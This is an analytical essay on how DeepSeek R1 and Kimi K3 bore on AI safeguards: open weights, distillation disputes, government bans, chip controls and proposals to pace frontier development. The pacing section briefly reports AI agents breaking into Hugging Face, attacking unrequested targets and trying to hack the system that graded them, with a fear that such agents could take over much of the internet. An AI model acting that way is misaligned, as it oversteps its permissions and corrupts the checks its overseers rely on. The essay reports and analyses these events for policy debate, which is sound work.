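Neither test measured how much R1 raised the chance of a disaster. The increase depends on how often the model complies and how much its answers help someone who already has a search engine and a library. A model that answers every question about weapons adds little risk if its answers are wrong or repeat a textbook. Measuring how much the answers help would take something like a controlled trial, with one group of novices using the model and another using only ordinary sources. Neither Anthropic nor CAISI reported such a trial for R1.

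The indirect evidence suggests the added risk was small in January 2025. Amodei did not think the models of the time were "literally dangerous in this way", and in April OpenAI judged its own best models too weak to pose severe biological risks. But Amodei expected models to become dangerous later that year or the next. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help with such weapons.

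From then on, how quickly open models caught up mattered much more. The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If the same gap applied to dangerous biological abilities, a closed model's protections would delay public access to them by about four months, unless the open model's developer took its own precautions. The gap may be longer for some dangerous skills. Kimi K3, for example, was much weaker at cyberattacks than at ordinary coding.

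### The case for open weights

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models could make the world less safe. Few countries can train a frontier model or even host one. He cites a survey that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the kind of chips AI needs. For other countries, an open model is one of the few ways to use AI without sending data abroad and depending on a foreign company.

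If governments cut off that supply without offering an alternative, he expects people to turn to smuggled chips, unofficial copies and providers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of how people use AI than they do now. He wants governments to leave the weights open and put the checks into the hardware, with chips that can verify what they are running and an international body, somewhat like the IAEA, to oversee them.

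His evidence shows that people evade restrictions. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using AI tools they had banned. But use can fall sharply even when some people evade a restriction, and most of his examples concern chips or workplace rules rather than model weights. The diffusion rule of January 2025 would have controlled only certain closed weights, and the US government dropped even that, so the prediction that limits on open models would backfire is largely untested. He acknowledges that his own remedy also has a gap, because the millions of chips already in use lack the hardware it needs.

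Open weights have a clearer benefit for safety research. Anyone with enough chips can test R1 without asking DeepSeek, study its internal computations and publish the results, even if they embarrass the company. Bengio conceded much the same point to Fu Ying before the Paris summit. With a closed model, outsiders can do only what the company permits. But a company can correct a known fault in a closed model for everyone, while a researcher who publishes a fault in R1 also reveals it to everyone still running the faulty version.

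Amodei, who had criticized R1, told ChinaTalk that the difference between open and closed models was overblown for some security purposes and that a model's power mattered most. He had no objection to open weights below a certain level of power, but above it he did not want China to get a model by either theft or release. He added that most of his essay on R1 would have been the same if DeepSeek had kept the weights closed.

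This is a sensible way to divide the question, but someone has to decide where the level is before the release, because nobody can reverse an open release later. A company that misjudges the danger of a closed model can still add protections afterwards.

### Distillation, or losing the abilities without losing the weights

Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't stop others from using its outputs to copy its abilities. Two days after the crash, OpenAI said it suspected DeepSeek of training on its outputs, but the question was never publicly settled. In February 2026, Anthropic made a far more detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, alleging that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

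| Company | Alleged exchanges | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 79% |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 21% |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1% |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said it had traced some of the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that the three companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at reasoning, coding and using software tools. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude for politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders.

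*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that critics met the accusation with scepticism and pointed to Anthropic's own use of other people's work. They cited, for example, the $1.5 billion it had agreed to pay authors after allegedly downloading their books from pirate libraries. Anthropic may be hypocritical, but that doesn't affect whether the copying took place or whether the copies were safe.

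In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, raised a more useful objection. He thought 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that the MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could have made a meaningful difference. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's exchanges come to about 1.5 to 4 billion tokens. Lambert's own team had used 20 billion in a comparable stage of training.

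Lambert also doubted that copying could explain how close the Chinese companies were to the frontier, because in large-scale reinforcement learning, the method behind R1, a rival's answers cannot replace a model's own attempts. He repeated the point in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, arguing that the strongest American models were too expensive to use as graders during reinforcement learning and would add little.

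The US government sided with Anthropic. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China of "industrial-scale" copying (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). But he also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models, according to LawAI. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, so the dispute is about permission and scale.

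In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of their strategy, probably with their government's knowledge. It alleged that DeepSeek had used American models to train both V3 and R1. The supporting list names 12 American models, but eight of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1 and could only have helped to train later versions. The agencies may have good evidence about the other four, all from the GPT-4 family, but the list is not a reason to reject what DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees.

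Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and threatened countermeasures. The ministry described distillation as common practice and pointed out that American companies had trained on Chinese models. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because R1's licence allows people to train on its outputs, while Anthropic's terms forbid rivals to train on Claude's. The ministry had used a similar defence in July. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* summarises it as a flat denial combined with the argument that everyone does it.

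Even if distillation explains little of China's progress, it makes a closed model's safety depend on what rivals do. Suppose Anthropic trains Claude to program well and blocks its use for cyberattacks. A rival that trains on Claude's harmless coding answers can get much of the programming skill without the blocks, because Anthropic's monitoring and bans apply only on its own servers. Anthropic warned that copied models were unlikely to keep its safeguards. The rival can add its own safeguards or publish the weights without any, and Anthropic can't control which it does.

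Distillation also connects this layer with export controls. Lambert described it as a shortcut to more compute, because a developer short of chips can buy answers generated on someone else's. He thought getting around an API ban was far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Anthropic argued instead that copying at scale also takes advanced chips, so restricting them limits both training and copying.

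Companies have responded by tightening checks on new accounts. They have also shared information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to a Bloomberg report that Fudan University cites. Some hide their models' reasoning from users, which makes copying harder but also prevents outside researchers from studying how the model reaches its answers. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing Gemini's reasoning to deter copying. A company could stop nearly all copying by closing its API and offering the model only within its own products, but Lambert doubts that any leading developer would give up its API business.

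### What government bans on DeepSeek can reach

Governments could keep R1 off their own computers, though they could not recall it. On 4 February 2025, two weeks after R1's release, Australia ordered government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service that month because they feared leaks and disliked its data collection (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

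The United States took much longer to adopt a general rule. A law passed in December 2025 addressed the use of DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' most sensitive systems. ETO AGORA describes a provision of this kind that covers contractors and exempts national security work and research. The Department of Homeland Security then ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek. The order was dated 24 July 2026 but not published until 20 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

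The order requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them at once, along with other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology. An agency must request any exception within 60 days of the order's issue. If the period began on the date of the order, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication.

The department's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's own app and servers. It warned that the service collects personal information, that Chinese law gives the state wide access to company systems, and that employees' prompts could reveal government secrets. An agency that ran R1 on its own disconnected servers would avoid those problems. The department also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses, a concern that does apply to a downloaded copy. CAISI's hijacking results give that concern some support, although they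 show that the models resist attacks poorly, not that anyone planted a weakness deliberately.

The order does not apply to private companies or individuals, and it could not stop someone abroad from using R1 to plan an attack. It will also be hard to enforce fully within government. DeepSeek's licence lets any company build R1 into a product, and the small models it trained on R1's outputs use Alibaba's and Meta's designs, so a buyer may not know that a product contains DeepSeek's work. *Washington issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek’s taillights* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, named Snowflake and Vercel as American companies that had already built DeepSeek's technology into their products.

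The department issued the order to protect government data, and the order can do that reasonably well without slowing DeepSeek at all. The editorial mocked the ban because DeepSeek had kept improving during the three months after the order's date, but that improvement does not show that the ban failed. The bans still do not replace the protections that open weights remove, because those protections were meant to stop people who would not comply with a ban, and the bans protect the people who do.

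### The four questions for closed weights

Once DeepSeek released R1's weights, keeping other models' weights closed no longer restricted access to near-frontier reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic still monitored their users and banned accounts, but people who wanted to avoid those controls now had a strong alternative. According to CAISI, downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025.

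DeepSeek affected this layer more directly than any other because it published the weights itself, so the change did not depend on what politicians said or how companies viewed the race. Governments named DeepSeek in their bans, and Altman cited Chinese open models as an important reason for publishing OpenAI's own.

Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had been releasing steadily better open models before R1, and according to the US agencies, Chinese companies had been copying closed models since at least late 2024. Without R1, another developer would probably have published a reasoning model as good as o1 in 2025. R1 brought that forward by months and came with a recipe that others could follow.

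Nobody can undo the release, and Chinese companies have since kept publishing models close to the frontier. Closed weights still give a company time to find and fix a new model's faults before an open equivalent appears, but how much time depends as much on Chinese developers as on the companies with closed models.

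## The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 as a second test

R1 came out on the day Trump took office, so its effects are hard to separate from those of a new government. Kimi K3, the next Chinese model to cause a similar stir, came out when he had been president for a year and a half. Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026, and within ten days Washington was again arguing about the American lead and about open weights. The comparison is still complicated, because American companies were also dealing with serious failures by their own models that summer.

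### A near-frontier model at a near-frontier price

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. Moonshot called it an open model and said it would publish the weights. On release, K3 came third behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. On a test of long office projects, such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations, it came second to Fable 5.

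R1 had been about as close to the best American models as K3 was, but it cost about one twenty-seventh as much as o1. Moonshot charged far more for K3, according to figures from Taboga.

| | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $3.00 | $5.00 | $10.00 | $1.40 |
| Price per million output tokens | $15.00 | $30.00 | $50.00 | $4.40 |
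| Cost of running the whole index | $2,437 | $3,443 | $5,631 | $712 |
| Output tokens per second | 33 | 69 | 73 | 177 |

The cost of running the whole index is the fairest price comparison, because K3 generated about 130 million tokens to complete it, while the median model generated only 63 million. K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the full index on K3 cost only 29% less. K3 was also the slowest of the six models that Taboga compared. GLM-5.2 was already available to buyers who mainly wanted a cheap Chinese model.

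### Two market falls of the same size

The American stock market fell by 1.5% around both releases, but investors sold different companies.

| | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| American-listed semiconductor companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
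| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not listed | −35.1% |

Taboga reads R1 as news about cost, and therefore about demand for chips, and K3 as news about supply, since one more company could now sell a model of roughly frontier quality at about the usual price. That mainly hurts companies that sell similar models and little else. Zhipu AI (Z.ai) had the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 came out. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open models, but they have other large businesses, and none of them lost more than 1.3%.

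Other news makes the July figures hard to interpret. Companies were reporting earnings, investors were already revaluing chip companies, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Alibaba also released a new model in the same few days (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*), which may have supported its shares. The July figures cover two trading days, while the January figures cover one. Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax was publicly traded in January 2025, so it is impossible to tell whether R1 would have lowered their share prices as much.

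Even so, a war and a revaluation of chip companies do not explain why Zhipu lost a third of its value while Xiaomi gained 3.9%. The Chinese prices therefore support Taboga's reading fairly well. The American prices fit it less well, because Alphabet and Meta have the kind of other businesses that he thinks protect a company, yet both fell further than Nvidia.

DeepSeek's V4 does not seem to have caused a comparable reaction in the spring of 2026. Taboga chose to compare R1 and K3, and Chow's short history of the shrinking lead goes straight from R1 to the models of July 2026. V4 was cheap, but CAISI put it about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas R1 had been no more than four months behind. Perhaps low prices were no longer surprising by then and only a model very close to the frontier could still cause alarm, though three releases are too few to be sure.

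### The lead shrinks to "weeks"

The day before K3 came out, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months. He said it could have been a year to 18 months if Chinese companies had not distilled American models (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Less than a week after K3's release, Chow wrote that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks".

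Opinion again shifted more than the evidence justified. British and American government testers soon found K3 far behind the best American models at turning browser flaws into attacks, and by late November estimates of the gap had returned to between three and nine months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

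Chhabra's claim about distillation implies that copying had cut the lead roughly in half. Taboga gives a reason to doubt that it could do so much. A model that learns by imitation sees only the situations its teacher got into, so it has no training for the situations its own mistakes create. If it has a probability ε of straying from the teacher's path at each step, the chance that it strays at least once in a task of T steps is

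1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

That is about 63% when ε is 1% and the task has 100 steps. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, trains a model on its own attempts, which teaches it to recover from its mistakes.

K3 fits both accounts. It did well on long tasks, where pure imitation should work worst. But it was strongest in the skills that Anthropic had accused Moonshot of copying from Claude. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using data from Claude to train K3. Taboga considers the question open, and Chhabra gave no calculation for his figure.

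### Chip controls after K3

Anthropic was calling for tighter chip controls well before K3. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor under American control in whether China could catch up. Anthropic similarly argued in an essay about 2028 that America's main task was to avoid squandering its advantage. When Chhabra spoke in July, Congress was already preparing bills to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The biggest change that followed, the November rule on renting chips abroad, had more to do with the Megaspeed scandal than with K3.

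K3 did less than R1 to undermine the argument for the controls, because it gave no sign that developers could manage with fewer chips. Within days of K3's release, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted one. Supporters of the controls had hoped for roughly this situation, in which a company has a frontier-class model but not enough chips to sell it, although rapid growth in demand may also have contributed to the shortage.

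### The letter defending open weights

By 22 July officials were asking whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models inside the United States, according to Chow. Two days later a group of technology companies published a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", urging officials not to restrict open models prematurely. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) counted 25 signatories at first and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. OpenAI soon joined, and Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) gave the total as 32. Anthropic still had not signed when The AI Daily Brief covered the letter a few days later.

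The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", such as modified copies that are hard to trace. They argued that:

- people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers' models;
- outside researchers can find and fix more faults when they can inspect a model;
- relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure;
- distillation is a normal technique, so governments should pursue unlawful copying without restricting the technique itself.

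Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, also reported a warning that restrictions could drive more users to Chinese AI systems. A ban on Chinese models alone would not obviously do this in the United States, but limits on American open models might well do it abroad.

The point about single points of failure is that if thousands of businesses depend on three closed models, one fault or one company's decision can affect all of them at once. More suppliers would reduce that risk, but they wouldn't prevent misuse, because an attacker needs only one model that complies. The signatories' argument that defenders would also have good models is stronger for cyberattacks, where defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws first, than for biological weapons.

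Many signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and Microsoft rents out computing power. Constantin noted that the companies that did not sign at first had a financial interest too, since closed developers would gain most from a crackdown.

After R1's release, Altman said OpenAI was on the wrong side of history about open models. Eighteen months later, OpenAI signed a public defence of open models, eight days after a Chinese one nearly matched its best model. Support for keeping weights closed had weakened in the American industry, partly because of Chinese competition.

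### Government testing and the White House accord

Trump had partly changed his mind about testing before K3 appeared. On 5 May 2026 his government announced agreements under which several developers would give CAISI access to new models before release, as EY noted in a client briefing. In early June he signed an order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models. An earlier draft had given the government 90 days for each review, but PPC Land reported that the final order gave it 30, after objections from industry and David Sacks.

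Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he disliked the earlier text. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Race framing had therefore helped to weaken the review two months before K3, even though the president did not think China had caught up.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement, which Trump called "morally binding", asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures, which had happened at American companies. Sacks said the companies were accepting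 responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

The companies police themselves under the accord, so the same commercial pressure could weaken all four layers at once. The layers may therefore provide less defence in depth than they appear to. Evaluators with a secure right to publish would be the most independent of the four.

Relations with China improved slightly. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But on 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down wider cooperation. A hotline lets each government learn of an accident quickly, but it doesn't require either one to slow down or share test results before an accident happens.

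### The proposals to slow frontier development

The strongest calls for restraint came from inside the leading companies. By 28 July, less than two weeks after K3's release, employees had published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Reece (2026) quoted its argument that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. An extract in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* shows that the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one.

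Amodei went further in mid-September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable, while continuing to train them. He gave two reasons:

- AI had begun to speed up its own development. Since roughly the summer, he wrote, models had been helping to build their successors, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control them.
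- OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. A large group of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can observe the problems directly in current models, and he thought an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

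His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government help, because such agreements can be legally difficult.
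3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

K3 was not one of Amodei's two reasons, and his thinking had begun to shift before its release. In June he had written that transparency laws, chip controls and better data on jobs were "not enough", and had cited the cyberattack abilities of his own company's Mythos Preview.

Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that was winning. Stanton (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and Republicans in Congress have mostly followed him. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but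 Trump can still veto their bills. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas were received coldly outside Anthropic.

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, with five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing itself. In September, he had suggested that a government could limit either the computing power for capabilities research or the release of models that were too capable for their safeguards. He now preferred the second method, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. This method lets companies keep using all their chips and release a stronger model sooner if they make it safer.

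Anthropic also now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help improve the next one, and it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay on the same day in favour of shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. Parekh points out that OpenAI proposed neither a waiting period nor enforcement, whereas Amodei wants an agency that could stop a training run.

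### Would slowing down help China?

Opponents of a slowdown argue that Chinese developers are only months behind and would not stop, so an American slowdown would let them catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, and insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

The possible cost depends on the size of the lead.

| Delay | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a nine-month lead |
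|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 15% | 5% |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 46% | 15% |
| 60-day wait, the low end of the proposed law | 66% | 22% |
| 90-day wait, the high end of the proposed law | 99% | 33% |

These shares are upper estimates for a single delay, because a company can keep working with its older models while it waits. But a legal waiting period would apply to every new generation of models, so the losses could add up unless China slowed down too.

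Amodei's answer relies on export controls on chips. In his second essay, the international step is to coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei backs MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, three measures to tighten the controls. Forethought's estimate of a nine-to-one American advantage in computing power supports this argument.

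This plan deliberately makes one safeguard, slowing down, depend on another, the chip controls. American companies can slow down with less fear of losing if the controls hold, but if smugglers, foreign data centres or a trade deal supply China with enough chips, the case for slowing down weakens too, which the engineers would call a cascade. The plan still has one advantage over those of 2024, because officials can count chips more reliably than they can measure a lead in months.

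The two parts may also conflict. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Chinese leaders who expect the controls to keep them permanently behind have less reason to accept limits on what they can build. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for limits it can verify. That would give China a reason to agree, but the United States would give up the advantage that allows it to slow down.

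### Restraint with a rival close behind

In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a smaller gap between teams makes every team less careful. K3 narrowed the visible gap, but support for restraint still grew. The model assumes that teams already know how dangerous it is to skip precautions. Real companies were still finding out, and they learned more about that danger from the break-in at Hugging Face than they learned about China from K3. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* also traces much of the growing alarm to that incident.

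Self-interest could explain some of the support. A leader such as Anthropic might like a rule that held everyone in place, while trailing companies might be glad to see the leader slow down. The training delays at Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore better evidence than the essays, because the companies lost time. But there is also evidence in the other direction, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after K3 and took first place on the Intelligence Index. Taboga mentions unconfirmed speculation that American companies keep finished models in reserve for such moments.

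Competition still seems to limit how much a company will do alone. Parekh noted that Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, though it wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of every company. The shorter wait may be only a first step, but a company that expected its rivals to keep going would have good reason to choose a short one.

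## How far the layers moved together, and why

All six layers had changed in some way by 20 July 2025, but not all of them got weaker, and many of the changes had begun before R1 came out. American companies became more cautious in the months after K3, so a strong Chinese model doesn't always weaken safeguards.

| Layer | Changed within six months? | Did the people responsible cite DeepSeek? | Already under way before R1? | Did the change last? |
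|---|---|---|---|---|
| US lead | Estimates fell; the real gap shrank, then grew again | Yes | Yes, the gap was already well under two years | Estimates stayed low |
| Export controls | Both tightened and loosened | Only for the H20 restriction, and not officially | Partly | The H20 restriction lasted three months |
| Restraint between rivals | Weak before, no stronger after | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though limited talks began in late 2026 |
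| Government safety bodies | The US duty to share test results ended; two institutes changed their names | Rarely | Mostly | The names did; US testing grew again in 2026 |
| Company commitments | Some loosened, some tightened | For earlier releases and open weights, not for safety frameworks | Mostly | Mostly, until later rewrites |
| Closed weights | Anyone could download near-frontier reasoning | Yes | Partly; R1 sped it up by months | Yes, permanently |

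No row reads yes, yes, no, yes, the pattern most rows would show if R1 had been a common cause of failure in all six layers, although the row for closed weights comes close. People cited DeepSeek far more in speeches, essays and hearings than in the documents that changed policy. The main exceptions are the government bans on DeepSeek's own products.

### The argument that the layers were really one

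On 28 January 2025, the day after the crash, Lintz argued that seven developments had together made many AI governance strategies obsolete. DeepSeek was fourth on his list.

| Development | What Lintz thought followed |
|---|---|
| Earlier forecasts of human-level AI | Plans that take several years may come too late |
| Trump's presidency | Advocates must rethink policies designed for a Democratic government |
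| Reasoning models such as o1 | Whoever can pay for more computing gets better answers |
| DeepSeek | The US lead is small, and anyone can copy the method |
| Spending on data centres | OpenAI may gain a decisive advantage, and the government is joining the race |
| More use of models inside companies before release | Rules that apply only at release will miss the most dangerous models |
| Little news coverage of extreme risks | Public concern is not reaching the people who decide |

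Someone who thinks R1 mattered more than the other six can make a simpler and stronger argument:

1. Several safeguards rested on the belief that the United States had a comfortable lead.
2. R1 destroyed that belief.
3. The safeguards weakened as a result.

If all three premises are true, the layers shared a single point of failure and gave much less protection than their number suggested. Lintz supports part of this. He thought recent events cast doubt on any strategy that relied on a large American lead, whether to gain a decisive advantage or to slow down for safety. His reasons were that China had caught up and that American companies probably could not stop China from stealing their model weights. The risk of theft would have threatened the lead even if DeepSeek had never existed.

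### Which safeguards needed a large lead

Plans for American developers to slow down on their own needed a lead over Chinese developers. A later forum post, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, accuses people in AI safety of assuming that Chinese developers hardly mattered. It quotes Connor Leahy, a well-known critic of the race to build human-level AI, as saying there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". Leahy replied that he had said this two years earlier, when only American companies were driving the race.

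Other readers rejected the charge. One argued that China still lacked computing power and that its ruling party still valued control, so most of the quoted predictions had not failed. Another accepted that people had been wrong about China's progress but saw no proof that China would refuse to slow down if the West did. The post's author chose only a few quotations. They are good evidence that some people dismissed China, but not that the whole movement had based its proposals on that belief.

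The other safeguards depend much less on a comfortable American lead. Chip controls are easier to defend when a rival is close behind. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons is useful whichever country is ahead, and Anthropic used R1 to argue for more of it. Closed weights do rely on closed models staying ahead of open ones, but an American company like Meta could also have ended that lead by releasing a strong enough open model.

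### What R1 did to belief in the lead

R1 persuaded many people that the lead was short, but the officials who mattered most still believed in it. The day after the crash, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was three to six months ahead, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He noted that o1 had come out about four months earlier, which is true of the preview but not of the full release in December. When a reporter asked Trump whether DeepSeek was a threat to national security, he said no and called it "a very good development" (Internet Governance Project, 2025). Trump had political reasons to sound calm, but his answer suggests he didn't think the country had just lost its lead.

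V3 was also less surprising than the headlines suggested, because its training cost was close to the existing trend. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Amodei added that the price of using a model had already fallen tenfold between the original GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a better model. The drop from o1's price to R1's was steeper, but price is a poor guide to efficiency because it includes the seller's profit.

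A commenter on Lintz's essay tried a different calculation, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the baseline:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet used its training compute at least four times as efficiently as GPT-4o.
- V3 used its training compute about 16 times as efficiently as GPT-4o.
- V3 was therefore up to four times as efficient as Sonnet.
- DeepSeek trained V3 more than half a year after Anthropic trained Sonnet.

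At Amodei's rate of progress, a fourfold gain should take a year. By this estimate V3 was on trend or somewhat ahead, depending on how much more than half a year had passed. The commenter also expected other developers to find most of V3's improvements within a few years anyway. In that case R1 mainly made people notice sooner that the lead was short.

### Did the safeguards weaken as a result?

Export controls gained support in the week of the crash. Amodei wrote that R1 made them "even more existentially important". In *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, Meyer (2025) reports that Robert Trager of Oxford University expected the White House to keep the controls on the most powerful chips, especially because DeepSeek had named access to chips as its biggest bottleneck. Trager also thought Trump would probably like the diffusion rule because it gave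 the United States leverage over other countries, but the government abandoned the rule in May.

Lintz was less hopeful about the controls. He thought AI might reach human level before the controls had time to work, and that China might already have enough chips to build such a system. This objection is more serious than the claim that R1 had made chips unimportant, but it depends as much on his forecast of AI progress as on what DeepSeek did.

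Trump had already revoked Biden's order when Sacks cited R1 to defend the decision, so the timing does not support R1 as the cause of the change in government safety bodies. Meyer notes that Sacks also wrongly suggested that China had no comparable restrictions, when it had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies.

The one-layer argument therefore fails for most of the six layers, but it applies to plans that relied on a long American lead to gain time for safety. R1 made those plans very hard to defend, even though the lead they required had probably never existed.

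### The change of administration as a rival explanation

Trump's return to office explains many of the policy changes better than R1 does. His government already disliked Biden's safety rules. RFID Journal's *DeepSeek Emergence Comes as Trump Focuses on AI* quotes officials' complaint that the old requirements would "threaten American technological leadership", which they wrote in the first days of the presidency, before the crash. Trump had also chosen Sacks as his AI adviser before the inauguration.

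The new government may have affected safeguards abroad too. Lintz wrote, without giving a source, that the EU and Britain were already scaling back their AI rules because they feared Trump would retaliate against limits on American companies. Britain's promise to keep its institute out of disputes about bias fits his claim but does not prove that ministers feared retaliation.

The election doesn't explain everything. It did not cause DeepSeek to publish R1's weights or analysts to cut their estimates of the US lead, and OpenAI was already rushing its safety tests in May 2024, before the election. The change of administration probably mattered more than R1 for government bodies and much of chip policy, and R1 mattered more for closed weights and opinion about the US lead. Race framing is older than both, and competition among American companies explains most of the pressure on their safety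 commitments.

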